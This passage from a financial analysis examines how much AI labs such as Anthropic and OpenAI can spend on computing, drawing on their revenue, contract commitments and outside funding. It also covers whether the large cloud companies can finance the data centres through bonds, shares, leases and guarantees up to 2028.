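| 2029 | 17 GW | 5 GW | 29% | $340 billion |
| 2030 | 28 GW | 7 GW | 25% | $560 billion |
| 2031 | 40 GW | 11 GW | 28% | $800 billion |

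The shares for later years are based on a lab keeping its newest racks for serving users and pretraining on the previous generation. For example, Nesov allocates about 7 GW of Rubin chips to pretraining at the end of 2029, because the next generation would by then be able to serve the largest models.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic earn

OpenAI's annualised revenue (recent sales extrapolated to a full year) rose from $13 billion in August 2025 to more than $40 billion a year later, according to You and Bye (2026), *An update on AI's most important number*. Anthropic's rose from $1 billion to $9 billion during 2025 and reportedly reached $65 billion by the end of July 2026. Their combined annualised revenue grew from $30 billion to $105 billion in about eight months. The Information had called projections of $85 billion for 2027 optimistic.

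The two figures are not quite comparable. When a cloud company sells their models, Anthropic counts the full price as revenue, while OpenAI counts only its own share. So in the budget formula, a dollar of Anthropic's revenue leaves less to spend on computing than a dollar of OpenAI's.

Anthropic's revenue rose from $11.6 billion in the second quarter to $17.0 billion in the third, and Digitec's *Anthropic's Q3 figures show a slowdown in growth* calculates that quarterly growth fell from 144% to 47%. The third quarter works out to $68 billion a year, barely above the $65 billion reported for the end of July, which suggests that sales grew slowly in August and September. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributes the slowdown to seasonal effects and a period when Anthropic's models compared poorly with its rivals', and expects growth to pick up again.

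At $300 billion of revenue, a lab could afford a 5 GW run without outside money. The table shows when each company would reach that level, starting from $65 billion for Anthropic and $40 billion for OpenAI.

| Revenue growth per year | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | end of 2027 | mid-2028 |
| 2 times | autumn 2028 | mid-2029 |
| 1.5 times | spring 2030 | summer 2031 |

Both companies have recently grown at least threefold a year. You and Bye expect growth to slow eventually, and think that the coding agents behind the 2026 surge may have caused a one-off jump, as ChatGPT did in 2023. But the two labs' combined growth has sped up every year since 2023, so earlier forecasts of a slowdown have been wrong. A lab that wants the chips at the end of 2028 has to sign contracts for most of them during 2027, before it knows which row of the table applies to it.

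### The share of revenue spent on computing

Anthropic's figures support a value of about 60% for s. It spent 201% of its revenue on computing in the first half of 2025 and 55% a year later, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues*. In the third quarter of 2026 it spent $9.9 billion, or 58% of revenue, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3* (2026). The share fell even though spending grew quickly. You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (2026) reports that Anthropic's spending rose from $433 million in 2023 to almost $40 billion a year now, and that OpenAI's is tripling each year.

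Anthropic spent 58% of its revenue on computing and made an operating loss of $567 million. Without a $2.0 billion donation charge, it would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion, or 8% of revenue. So without that charge, it could have spent about 67% of its revenue on computing and still broken even. A lab can spend a larger share only by cutting other costs or using outside money.

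OpenAI probably spent about as much on computing in 2025 as it earned, or more. Its reported accounts for that year, cited in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, show revenue of $13.1 billion and costs of $34 billion. Close to half of those costs went to Microsoft, its largest supplier of computing, though some of that money may have paid for other things. For 2026, Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI has committed roughly $50 billion to computing, more than its annualised revenue of about $40 billion in August.

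### What the labs have promised to pay

By early November 2026, Anthropic had signed contracts worth about $895 billion, nearly all for computing. About $70 billion is due within 12 months and $447.5 billion before December 2030, according to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing*. Anthropic cannot easily get out of most of the largest contracts.

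| Supplier | Amount | Runs until | Can Anthropic leave early? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcom (Google's TPUs) | $161.2 billion | five years from delivery | only if Broadcom defaults |
| Google | $121.3 billion | 2033 | only if Google breaks the contract |
| SpaceX | up to $120.5 billion | 2029 | yes, with 90 days' notice from early 2027 |
| Amazon | at least $110 billion | 2036 | only if Amazon breaks the contract |
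| Microsoft | at least $44.9 billion | 2033 | only if Microsoft breaks the contract or delivers late |
| Nscale | up to $44.6 billion | 2033 | only if Nscale delivers late or falls short |
| Lambda | $41.3 billion | 2034 | partly, if Lambda can't secure its site |

Anthropic also expects to spend $125–150 billion more on Google's chips and over $20 billion with AMD, but those deals have no fixed price and the total leaves them out.

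These sums can go straight into the budget formula in place of s × revenue.

| Lab and period | Computing bill per year | Whole fleet at $12 billion per GW | One third of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, third quarter of 2026 | $40 billion | 3.3 GW | 1.1 GW |
| OpenAI, 2026 | $50 billion | 4.2 GW | 1.4 GW |
| Anthropic, the year to September 2027 | $70 billion | 5.8 GW | 1.9 GW |
| Anthropic, October 2027 to November 2030, average | about $119 billion | 9.9 GW | 3.3 GW |
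| OpenAI, 2028 | $121 billion | 10.1 GW | 3.4 GW |

The OpenAI figure for 2028 is the company's own projection, reported by SaaStr. SaaStr also reports that OpenAI expected to lose $85 billion that year and to break even only after 2030. At these rates, neither lab's plans reach a 5 GW training run by 2028, though new contracts could change that quickly. Anthropic's minimum purchase commitments, which exclude equipment leases, rose from $55 billion to $314 billion in the first nine months of 2026.

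The third-quarter row probably overstates Anthropic's capacity. Half of the money went to short-term contracts, and at SpaceX's price that half buys about 0.4 GW. The other half buys about 1.6 GW at $12 billion. The fleet would then average 2 GW, a third of which is about 0.7 GW.

The prospectus describes the weakness in this position. Anthropic charges customers mainly by use, and much of its revenue has no long-term contract, while its computing bills are large and fixed (Rubio-Licht, 2026, *Anthropic’s spending exposes AI’s profit problem*). If sales stopped growing at $68 billion a year and other costs stayed at about $22 billion, Anthropic would lose about $24 billion in the first year and about $73 billion in each year after that. Starting with $132 billion, it would run out of money in early 2029. Its share sale has since raised about $81 billion, the Associated Press reported in November.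 In the terms Anthropic filed two days before the sale (*Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement*, 2026), existing shareholders were offering only about 3% of the shares, so nearly all of the money should have gone to the company. That would postpone the date to the spring of 2030. Anthropic could postpone it further by cancelling the SpaceX contract, which will cost about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX delivers everything.

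A complete halt to growth is an extreme assumption, since Anthropic's revenue grew 47% in its weakest recent quarter. Digitec calculates that if revenue kept growing at that rate, it would total about $200 billion over the next four quarters, nearly three times the $70 billion due for computing. With its commitments, Anthropic is betting that revenue will reach roughly $200 billion a year by the end of the decade, the level at which $119 billion of computing would take 60% of it.

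### Outside money

Investors' money can add as much to a lab's budget as its revenue does. If Anthropic spent its roughly $210 billion of cash evenly over four years, it would add about $52 billion a year to its computing budget. At $12 billion per gigawatt, that would pay for another 4.4 GW, of which about 1.5 GW would go to the largest run. But Anthropic would have no cash left in reserve if revenue came in late.

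Anthropic has so far spent little of the money it has raised. Mowshowitz counts $141 billion raised and about $131 billion on hand, and reports positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of 2026. The Decoder reported around mid-2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic together were burning more than $30 billion a year, mostly on training. If both accounts are right, nearly all of that was OpenAI's.

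Some of the outside money comes from suppliers. Amazon committed another $25 billion to Anthropic in April 2026, $5 billion of it up front, according to InterCapital. UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments* describes an agreement under which Anthropic can pay up to $42 billion of its lease bills to Broadcom with notes that convert into shares. The notes carry 9% interest. If Anthropic misses revenue targets, the rate rises to 13% and Broadcom can convert the notes at 85% of the market price. This kind of financing is therefore most expensive when revenue is late, which is when the lab would need it.

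The formula shouldn't count loans against leased hardware as outside money, because it already includes the rent. In October 2026, Bank of America, Citi, Morgan Stanley and Blackstone agreed to finance $63 billion of Broadcom equipment, which a new company will buy and lease to Anthropic. The loans spare Anthropic the up-front cost, but it still has to pay the rent.

Epoch AI concludes from Anthropic's earlier deals that finance is unlikely to limit the labs in the near term. Lenders put together much of the first $50 billion or so in early 2026, before the company's revenue surged. Broadcom, Apollo and Blackstone want to use the same structure for more than 20 GW of equipment for several labs by 2028. The evidence is good for the next two years but weaker for a lab borrowing on its own, since lenders put up only $4.5 billion of the $34.5 billion for TPUs without Broadcom's backing. Digitec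 reports that Blackstone expects rating agencies to place Anthropic just below investment grade, which would make ordinary borrowing more expensive.

### The case for spending far more

Economic models of AI can justify much larger budgets than any lab has today. Epoch AI's GATE model (2025) combines three calculations: how much computing it takes to automate a given share of the economy's tasks, how much that automation raises output, and how much of the output people should invest in more computing instead of consuming. Automation raises output, the extra output pays for more chips, and the chips automate more tasks. If enough computing could achieve full automation, the best level of investment in the model is many times what companies spend now.

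The investor in the GATE model collects every gain in the economy, whereas a lab collects only what its customers pay. When labs compete, customers keep much of the benefit, so a budget that is right for society could bankrupt a lab that adopted it. GATE's result also depends on the assumption that more computing will automate most work, which sceptics dispute.

Recent revenue makes the argument more plausible than it seemed in 2025. You and Bye note that if revenue kept tripling every year, the industry would be as large as today's world economy in about six years. They don't forecast this, but they think each further year of such growth would be evidence that AI is on a different path from earlier technologies. They also expect revenue to keep rising for some time even if models stopped improving, because many people and companies haven't adopted them yet.

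The elasticity rule also supports a larger training run while the market is growing this fast. A lab that expects its profit to triple can justify spending more even if the run makes the product only slightly better. A lab that buys too little compute loses sales it can't recover, as Anthropic did in 2026. *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors* argues that Sam Altman was right to buy early and that Anthropic would be hurt by its caution.

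### The case for spending less

More computing for training means less for paying customers. In the first half of 2026 Anthropic earned about $6.80 for each dollar it spent on serving customers, and it could not meet demand. Using a gigawatt to train a model for three months means giving up the sales it could have brought in, so the training run has to earn back those sales as well as the rent. Anthropic still put about two thirds of its computing into uses other than serving customers, which only makes sense if it expects the next models to be worth a great deal more.

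Those models may sell for only a short time. In Amodei's example, a model brings in twice its training cost in a year. If a cheaper rival matched it after six months and sales then stopped, the lab would recover only its training cost and have nothing left to cover serving costs. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* finds that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, trail the best closed models by six to seven months in cybersecurity. At Anthropic's recent ratio of up to nine, six months of sales would still be very profitable. The risk is greatest for a lab whose returns are close to those in Amodei's example.

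Rivals can also copy more cheaply than the leader can explore. Most research computing goes to finding out what works, so a follower who learns the answer can avoid much of the cost. OpenAI's final training runs in 2024 cost about $500 million of the $5 billion it spent on research computing, which suggests that a follower who copied perfectly could have matched them for a tenth of the total. Denain and Wu expected followers to put a larger share of their money into final runs. MiniMax does, but Z.ai doesn't fit the pattern, and three companies are too few to settle the question. Anthropic has accused MiniMax of distillation, which means training a model on the output of another, and says that MiniMax extracted more than 13 million exchanges from Claude.

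Distillation also makes revenue harder to interpret. Developers who copy Claude pay for the tokens they use, so some of Anthropic's sales may come from customers who are building its competitors. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Heads Into IPO With $567M Operating Loss, 1,127% Revenue Growth* notes that the amended prospectus doesn't disclose the amount.

Customers don't always leave when a rival catches up. In June PitchBook (2026) conservatively estimated that Anthropic's existing customers would spend 140% of what they had spent a year earlier. The prospectus puts the figure at about 900%. The higher figure mostly reflects a boom in use, though, and customers who pay by use can cut back as quickly as they expanded.

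There is also little sign that the lab with the largest training budget earns the most. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic almost certainly had much less computing capacity than OpenAI in 2025, yet Anthropic overtook it in revenue in 2026. SaaStr reports that Anthropic expected its training costs to peak at about $30 billion a year, a quarter of what OpenAI planned to spend on computing in 2028. Part of Anthropic's revenue lead comes from how it counts cloud sales, and the two companies sell to different customers, so the comparison can't show what either would have earned with a larger run. It does suggest that coding skill and business customers mattered more in 2026 than the size of the training system. A lab that draws that conclusion would put its next gigawatt into more experiments and faster releases, work that can run on several smaller sites.

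## Whether the cloud companies can fund it

The cloud companies have to buy the chips before the labs pay to use them. Until recently, the largest cloud companies paid for nearly all their data centres with cash from their own businesses. That changed within about 18 months, according to the financial data company FactSet (2026). New debt at Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle rose from 9% of capital spending in fiscal 2024 to 32% in the year to mid-2026.

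### Capex against operating cash flow

Epoch AI projected that the five companies' capex would overtake their operating cash flow around the third quarter of 2026. Capex was growing by about 70% a year and operating cash flow by about 23%. Epoch AI fitted a constant growth rate to each series, using quarterly filings from the second quarter of 2023 to the first quarter of 2026. It left out new finance leases, because signing one uses little cash.

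The date varies between the second and fourth quarters of 2026 if the fit starts earlier, and adjusting for seasonality delays it by about a quarter. A bigger weakness is that the method only extends past growth. New data centres take time to fill with customers, so operating cash flow could speed up a year or two after a surge in spending, and a fitted trend would not capture this.

Third-quarter results offer a check on whether the cloud companies can fund the spending. Amazon's row in the table is an estimate. Its capex figure, $75.9 billion, comes from a Chinese account of Amazon's investor call, and its operating cash flow is a quarter of the $168.3 billion that Amazon reported for the past twelve months.

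| Company | Operating cash flow, Q3 2026 | Cash capex | Free cash flow | When Epoch AI's trend turned negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | about $42 billion | $75.9 billion | about −$34 billion | mid-2026 |
| Alphabet | $42.3 billion | $51.4 billion | −$9.1 billion | early 2027 |
| Meta | $32.8 billion | $34.9 billion | −$2.1 billion | third quarter of 2027 |
| Microsoft | $58.0 billion | $39.4 billion | $18.6 billion | third quarter of 2028 |
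| Four together | about $175 billion | about $202 billion | about −$26 billion | not given |

Epoch AI's forecast for the group was right. Including Oracle, the fifth company, would make the shortfall larger, since its capital spending was 174% of its operating cash flow in the fiscal year to May 2026, according to The Next Web's *Big Tech's AI spending is catching up with its cash flow* (2026).

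Alphabet and Meta ran short of cash earlier than forecast. Alphabet burned $5.9 billion in the second quarter of 2026, its first cash burn in 22 years as a public company, according to CNA's *Alphabet stock sinks as search woes cause revenue miss, cash burn worsens*. Meta's third-quarter shortfall was its first since it listed in 2012, according to finanzen.at's *Should Investors Buy the Meta Platforms Dip?* (2026). TradingCenter.it's *Azioni Meta, ricavi in crescita e cassa negativa* (2026) notes that the quarter also included a $9.9 billion legal charge, which uses cash when Meta pays it.

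Alphabet would have nearly broken even without a $5.2 billion European fine and a $3.2 billion increase in inventory, which seems to be mostly TPU systems to sell. The fine is a one-off, but the inventory may keep growing because Alphabet has only recently begun selling whole TPU systems. To meet its guidance, Alphabet also has to spend at least $63 billion in the fourth quarter, compared with operating cash flow of about $52 billion in the same quarter of 2025. Analysts expect its free cash flow to stay negative until the quarter ending in September 2027, according to Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL Stock Slumps 11% After-Hours* (2026).

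Microsoft's surplus was about $10 billion more than analysts expected, according to CNA's *Microsoft's cloud growth, cash flow offer respite from AI spending fears*, but late deliveries held down its capex. Microsoft also uses finance leases more than the others do, and those don't reduce its free cash flow. Asianet Newsable's *MSFT Stock Gains 3% After-Hours As AI Demand Powers Q1 Cloud Revenue* reports that Microsoft still expects positive cash flow for the full fiscal year to June 2027.

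Twelve-month totals smooth out one-off items. Fitzgerald puts the four companies' combined free cash flow at $62 billion for the year to September 2026, down from $209 billion a year earlier. Amazon's was −$42.4 billion and Alphabet's was $19.7 billion, which leaves about $85 billion for Microsoft and Meta together. Amazon's twelve-month figure was −$7.6 billion three months earlier, according to advertising.gr's *Amazon* (2026).

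All four companies are still profitable. *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Alphabet's operating income rose by 30% while its operating cash flow fell by 13%. Its depreciation was $8.4 billion, about a sixth of what it spent on property and equipment that quarter. The rest will reduce its profits in later years.

### Reserves, bonds and new shares

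A company can first spend its savings. Alphabet had $265.1 billion in cash and marketable securities at the end of September, according to IBTimes UK's *Investors Dump Alphabet Stock After Profit Miss* (2026). If Alphabet spends $300 billion on capex in 2027 and its operating cash flow grows by 13%, as it did in the first nine months of 2026, it will be about $90 billion short for the year. Its savings would cover almost three such years. Shareholders bear the cost because the company can't use the same money to buy back shares, and Alphabet bought back none in the third quarter.

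The Bank of England expects hyperscalers to issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, over twice as much as in 2025, according to Dow Jones' *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). At 5.75%, the rate on Anthropic's Broadcom-backed debt, interest would be about $17.5 billion a year. The four largest companies can easily afford this, since they generate about $700 billion of operating cash a year at the third-quarter rate. Repayment is harder to judge, because a company that buys chips with a ten-year bond will still owe the money after it has replaced the chips.

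Lenders have become a little less eager. FactSet reports that Amazon's recent $25 billion bond drew orders for 2.5 times the amount on offer, compared with 3.2 times for its March issue.

New shares never have to be repaid, but they reduce existing owners' portion of future profits. In June 2026 Alphabet arranged to raise $84.75 billion by selling shares, the largest such deal by any listed company. Of that, $44.75 billion was for general purposes, including AI capital spending, and included $10 billion from the investment company Berkshire Hathaway. Alphabet is selling the other $40 billion gradually on the stock market, mainly to cover the taxes due when employees receive shares. This frees cash for data centres that Alphabet would otherwise have spent on the taxes. In the third quarter, it raised $12.4 billion from these gradual sales and $28.7 billion from bonds. Meta plans a new class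 of non-voting shares to raise money for its own spending.

FactSet thinks one reason for selling shares early was to raise money before the labs sold their own shares. Anthropic has since sold about $81 billion of shares, and FactSet expected OpenAI to follow in 2027. The cloud companies and their largest customers are therefore raising money from many of the same investors.

### Leases, commitments and joint ventures

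When a cloud company leases a building, someone else borrows the money to build it, and the cloud company pays rent once it opens. In July, FactSet counted about $820 billion of lease commitments that the five companies did not yet show as debt. Oracle had the most for its size. Its leases run for 15 to 19 years, begin between its 2027 and 2029 fiscal years, and add up to almost three times its planned capex for the year to May 2027.

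A company that leases a building instead of buying it avoids the capex, so its free cash flow is higher at first. Under an ordinary lease, it pays rent as a running cost, which lowers its operating cash flow every year until the lease ends. Comparing capex with operating cash flow therefore understates what the companies have agreed to spend.

Alphabet had $924.4 billion of purchase commitments (contracts to buy things in the future) at the end of September, according to *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo, 2026). That is more than five times its operating cash flow over the past year. The total includes chips, servers, electricity and video rights, and the contracts run past 2031, so only part of it will become capex. Alphabet also had $130.5 billion of leases for data centres and energy that had not yet started.

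Alphabet has guaranteed up to $98.5 billion of other companies' costs for data centres and power equipment, and will pay only if those companies can't. Its support for the data centres that Fluidstack rents for Anthropic works this way. The guarantees let smaller developers borrow, and Alphabet gets computing capacity built without paying for it up front.

Joint ventures combine several of these methods. Meta's share of the cost of its Louisiana and Texas ventures is about $8.2 billion, and its partners must provide the other $32.8 billion. Meta will start paying rent on the Texas site in 2028 and the Louisiana site in 2029. It therefore avoids most of the building cost in the years when it is buying the most equipment, but pays rent later.

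| Source of money | When the cloud company pays | Who loses if AI earns too little |
|---|---|---|
| Cash reserves | at once | its shareholders |
| Bonds | interest yearly, the rest at the end | its shareholders, then the bondholders |
| New shares | never, except through dividends | old and new shareholders |
| Leases | over 15 years or more | the cloud company, or the landlord's lenders if it defaults |
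| Purchase commitments | on delivery | the cloud company, or the supplier if it defaults |
| Guarantees | only if the other company fails | the cloud company |
| Joint ventures | a share at the start, then rent | the cloud company and its partners |

These arrangements give the cloud company more time to pay, but in most of them it still bears the loss if AI earns less than expected, unless it defaults.

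### Who repays the money

Customers eventually have to pay for all of this spending, and two of them, OpenAI and Anthropic, account for a large share of the revenue the cloud companies have under contract. At the end of September, Microsoft had a backlog of $677 billion in signed business it had yet to deliver. OpenAI made up at least $218 billion of the June backlog, which was almost as large, and Anthropic has promised Microsoft at least $44.9 billion. If most of both amounts is still in the backlog, the two labs account for nearly two fifths of it.

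Google Cloud's backlog was $561 billion. Anthropic's $121.3 billion contract with Google would be about 22% of that if Google had signed all of it by the end of September. Amazon is due at least $110 billion from Anthropic and signed a new agreement with OpenAI in the third quarter. Together these contracts come to nearly $500 billion, excluding Oracle's, though Oracle is building much of its new capacity for OpenAI. Anthropic and OpenAI's combined annualised revenue was about $105 billion in the summer of 2026, so they can pay for these contracts only if their revenue keeps growing or they keep raising money.

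Some of the money the labs pay the cloud companies originally came from those companies. Suppose a cloud company buys $10 billion of a lab's shares, and the lab spends the money renting that company's computers. The company has received no new cash from outside and has had to supply the computing. But its operating cash flow is $10 billion higher, and its free cash flow includes that increase and excludes the share purchase. Both measures therefore make the company's position look better than it is.

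Amazon has committed $25 billion to Anthropic. In the third quarter of 2025 it also reported pre-tax gains of $9.5 billion on its Anthropic investments, although these didn't bring in any cash. Alphabet's backlog includes a $16.8 billion contract with Crux AI, a joint venture in which Google owns a minority stake. Bloomberg's *AI firms' $4 trillion exposure amplifies global market risks* (2026) describes fears of a "Bank of Nvidia" because the chip maker also backs companies in its supply chain.

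Anthropic depends less on investors' money than OpenAI does, because its revenue now exceeds its computing bill, while OpenAI's computing commitments for 2026 exceed its annualised revenue. The greater danger for the cloud companies is that several losses could come at once. If Anthropic stopped paying, Google would lose revenue it had counted on, might have to pay under its guarantees, and would still have to buy the chips it had ordered. Its Anthropic shares would also lose value. The size of its losses would depend on whether other customers wanted the capacity. They would in late 2026, when demand exceeds supply, but a large lab would be most likely to fail when demand was weak.

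### The revenue gap, then and now

David Cahn, a partner at the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital, made the best-known argument that AI earns too little to justify its cost. In *AI's $600B Question* (2024), he started from the $150 billion a year that Nvidia was on course to earn from data-centre chips. He doubled it because chips were about half the cost of an AI data centre, then doubled it again to give the companies using the chips a 50% gross margin. By this calculation, AI needed to bring in $600 billion of revenue a year. Cahn allowed $100 billion for what it might already earn, a figure he thought generous, leaving a gap of $500 billion.

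The same calculation gives a much larger figure for 2026. FactSet expects the five American companies to spend about $380 billion on processors and servers that year, and four times that is $1.5 trillion. Not all of those servers are for AI, and Cahn's first doubling is a little high, since servers account for 60% of the yearly cost in Epoch AI's model rather than half. The equipment also earns money for more than one year. Spread over five years, the 2026 purchases would need about $300 billion of revenue a year. If the companies bought as much every year, they would need $1.5 trillion a year by the fifth year.

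OpenAI and Anthropic earn about a third of that first $300 billion. The cloud companies' revenue has grown faster than sceptics in 2024 expected. In the third quarter of 2026, the combined revenue of AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft's Azure was running at an annual rate about $157 billion higher than a year earlier. The 2026 equipment has to earn the cloud companies about $150 billion a year, leaving out Cahn's second doubling, which covers the profits of the companies that rent the chips. One year's growth in cloud revenue about matches that amount, though some of it came from ordinary computing, sales of TPU systems and labs spending investors' money. So far, revenue has grown quickly enough that the companies could plausibly close the gap.

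### Managements, sceptics and the Bank of England

When asked about Amazon's spending, chief executive Andy Jassy told investors, "We can fund this plan." He said spreading the spending over 25 years might be more convenient, but the opportunity was here now. D'Innocenzio reports that Jassy expects AWS to become a business with revenue of more than $1 trillion within five to ten years.

Amazon would need to borrow for at least two more years even if everything went to plan. AWS is earning revenue at a rate of $184 billion a year, with an operating margin of about 39%. If it grows by 40% a year for two years, as chief executive Andy Jassy expects, it will have about $177 billion more annual revenue and, at the same margin, $68 billion more operating income. Adding that to today's operating cash flow gives about $237 billion a year before extra tax, and depreciation would add more because it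 uses no cash. That would roughly pay for the $220 billion Amazon is spending in 2026, but Amazon plans to spend considerably more in 2027.

FactSet also sees the risk as manageable for most of the group. Four of the five companies have total debt of no more than about one year's earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation. Rating agencies typically consider a downgrade when debt minus cash reaches 1.0 to 1.5 times those earnings, and the four largest companies are well below that range.

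Oracle is the exception. In July S&P cut its credit rating to BBB−, one step above the speculative grade that many investors can't hold. S&P cited rising capex, negative free cash flow and dependence on a few customers. Moody's rated Oracle one step higher but warned that it might cut the rating. In October Oracle promised to raise no more than $20 billion of additional AI financing through its 2030 fiscal year and said its capex would peak in this fiscal year and the next. Being this close to losing its investment-grade rating gives Oracle less room to keep building, even if it signs more contracts.

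Shareholders at the stronger companies have grown more cautious too. Alphabet's shares fell about 10% after its third-quarter results, and Amazon's and Meta's about 7%. Jeremy Saltsburg of Check Capital told Reuters that a 2027 capex figure of $300 billion could scare the market. Freddy Lavric of Winthrop Capital thought companies would need two to three years to show that the spending raises revenue and margins. Microsoft's shares rose the same day Alphabet's fell, which suggests investors objected more to the cash burn than to the spending itself.

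In the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published in November, its Financial Policy Committee called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and warned that stress in one area was more likely to spread. It put hyperscalers' debts and commitments at just over $4 trillion, nearly six years of the four largest companies' operating cash flow. According to EconoTimes' *Bank of England Estimates Potential Hyperscaler Exposure* (2026), the total includes leases, purchase contracts and guarantees as well as debt, and measures obligations rather than losses. It covers SpaceX and Oracle as well as the four largest companies, according to Faisal (2026), in *Bank of England Warns AI's $4 Trillion Financing Web Could Spread Stress*. Alphabet's purchase commitments, guarantees and leases that have not yet begun alone come to about $1.15 trillion.

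Losses on AI investments could spread in two ways. Lenders who lose money on one data centre might refuse to finance similar ones, and the Bank of England says some private credit funds have already become more selective. Investors who lose money on AI shares might also have to sell other assets, including government bonds, to repay their debts. Neither has yet done much damage. Reuters' *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* reports that major share indices fell by 4–6% over three months with little effect on other markets, and the Bank considers the UK financial system resilient.

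The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2025) cited industry estimates that AI infrastructure would cost more than $5 trillion over five years, with about half coming from outside sources, mostly as debt. That averages about $500 billion a year of outside money for the whole industry. The cloud companies' borrowing in 2026 is consistent with that estimate.

### The shortfall in 2027 and 2028

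In September, an analyst at a London research firm presented a forecast that Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta would spend $1.8 trillion on capital investment through 2028. Their underlying businesses would generate about $1.2 trillion of cash, leaving a shortfall of $600 billion (Saxena, 2026, *Capex to Consume Nearly All Hyperscaler Operating Cash Flow in 2026*).

The estimate of $1.8 trillion in capital spending is too low if it starts in 2026. Guidance for that year and Fitzgerald's $1 trillion for 2027 add up to about $1.73 trillion, which would leave almost nothing for 2028. The estimate makes more sense as a total for 2027 and 2028, or $900 billion a year. In July, FactSet similarly forecast that the five companies' cash capex would pass $900 billion by fiscal 2028. But the $1.2 trillion of cash would then be $600 billion a year, less than the $700 billion or so that the four companies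 already generate. Both figures look too low, and the errors partly cancel out.

A new estimate can start from that $700 billion. Operating cash flow might grow by 23% a year, which is Epoch AI's trend, or by 13%, which is Alphabet's rate so far in 2026. The lower capex case uses Fitzgerald's $1 trillion for 2027 and the 9% growth in Vanguard's consensus for 2028. The higher case uses TrendForce's 60% growth for 2027, which brings the four companies' capex to about $1.17 trillion, and the same 9% growth for 2028.

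| Capex, 2027 and 2028 together | Shortfall if cash flow grows 23% a year | Shortfall if cash flow grows 13% a year |
|---|---|---|
| $2.09 trillion | about $170 billion | about $400 billion |
| $2.44 trillion | about $520 billion | about $760 billion |

A reasonable central estimate of the shortfall is $400–500 billion over the two years, and $600 billion is well within the range. Finance leases reduce the immediate need for cash, because the capex forecasts include equipment that the companies will pay for gradually. Dividends and share buybacks would increase it. The shortfall also differs by company. Microsoft had a surplus of about $75 billion a year at the third-quarter rate, which won't go to Amazon or Alphabet. If Microsoft kept that surplus, the other three companies would need to find about $150 billion more over the two years than the table shows.

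That brings the outside money to about $550–650 billion over two years, or roughly $300 billion a year. Hyperscalers are already issuing bonds at that rate, so the four largest companies can probably pay for their plans through 2028 if investors keep lending as much as they did in 2026. The companies have reserves and could sell more shares if bond buyers became reluctant. A long loss of confidence would be harder to manage, because it would affect bonds, shares and the labs' ability to pay at the same time.

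The companies could also spend less by delaying purchases of short-lived equipment, as Microsoft has told its investors. In the long run, though, FactSet expects companies that own more of this equipment to have to spend more each year on replacements. A company can postpone buying chips for growth, but if it stops replacing old ones, it loses capacity that customers are paying for. Alphabet also has less room to cut because of its $924.4 billion of commitments.

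A 5 GW training system would add to the shortfall only if a company built it on top of its existing plans. Spread over three years, the central cost estimate of $250 billion is about $83 billion a year. Microsoft's free cash flow at the third-quarter rate would nearly cover that. Alphabet could pay for the system by spending almost its entire reserve. Amazon would have to raise all the money from outside, in addition to the outside money it already needs, unless it cancelled other projects or persuaded partners to own the buildings.
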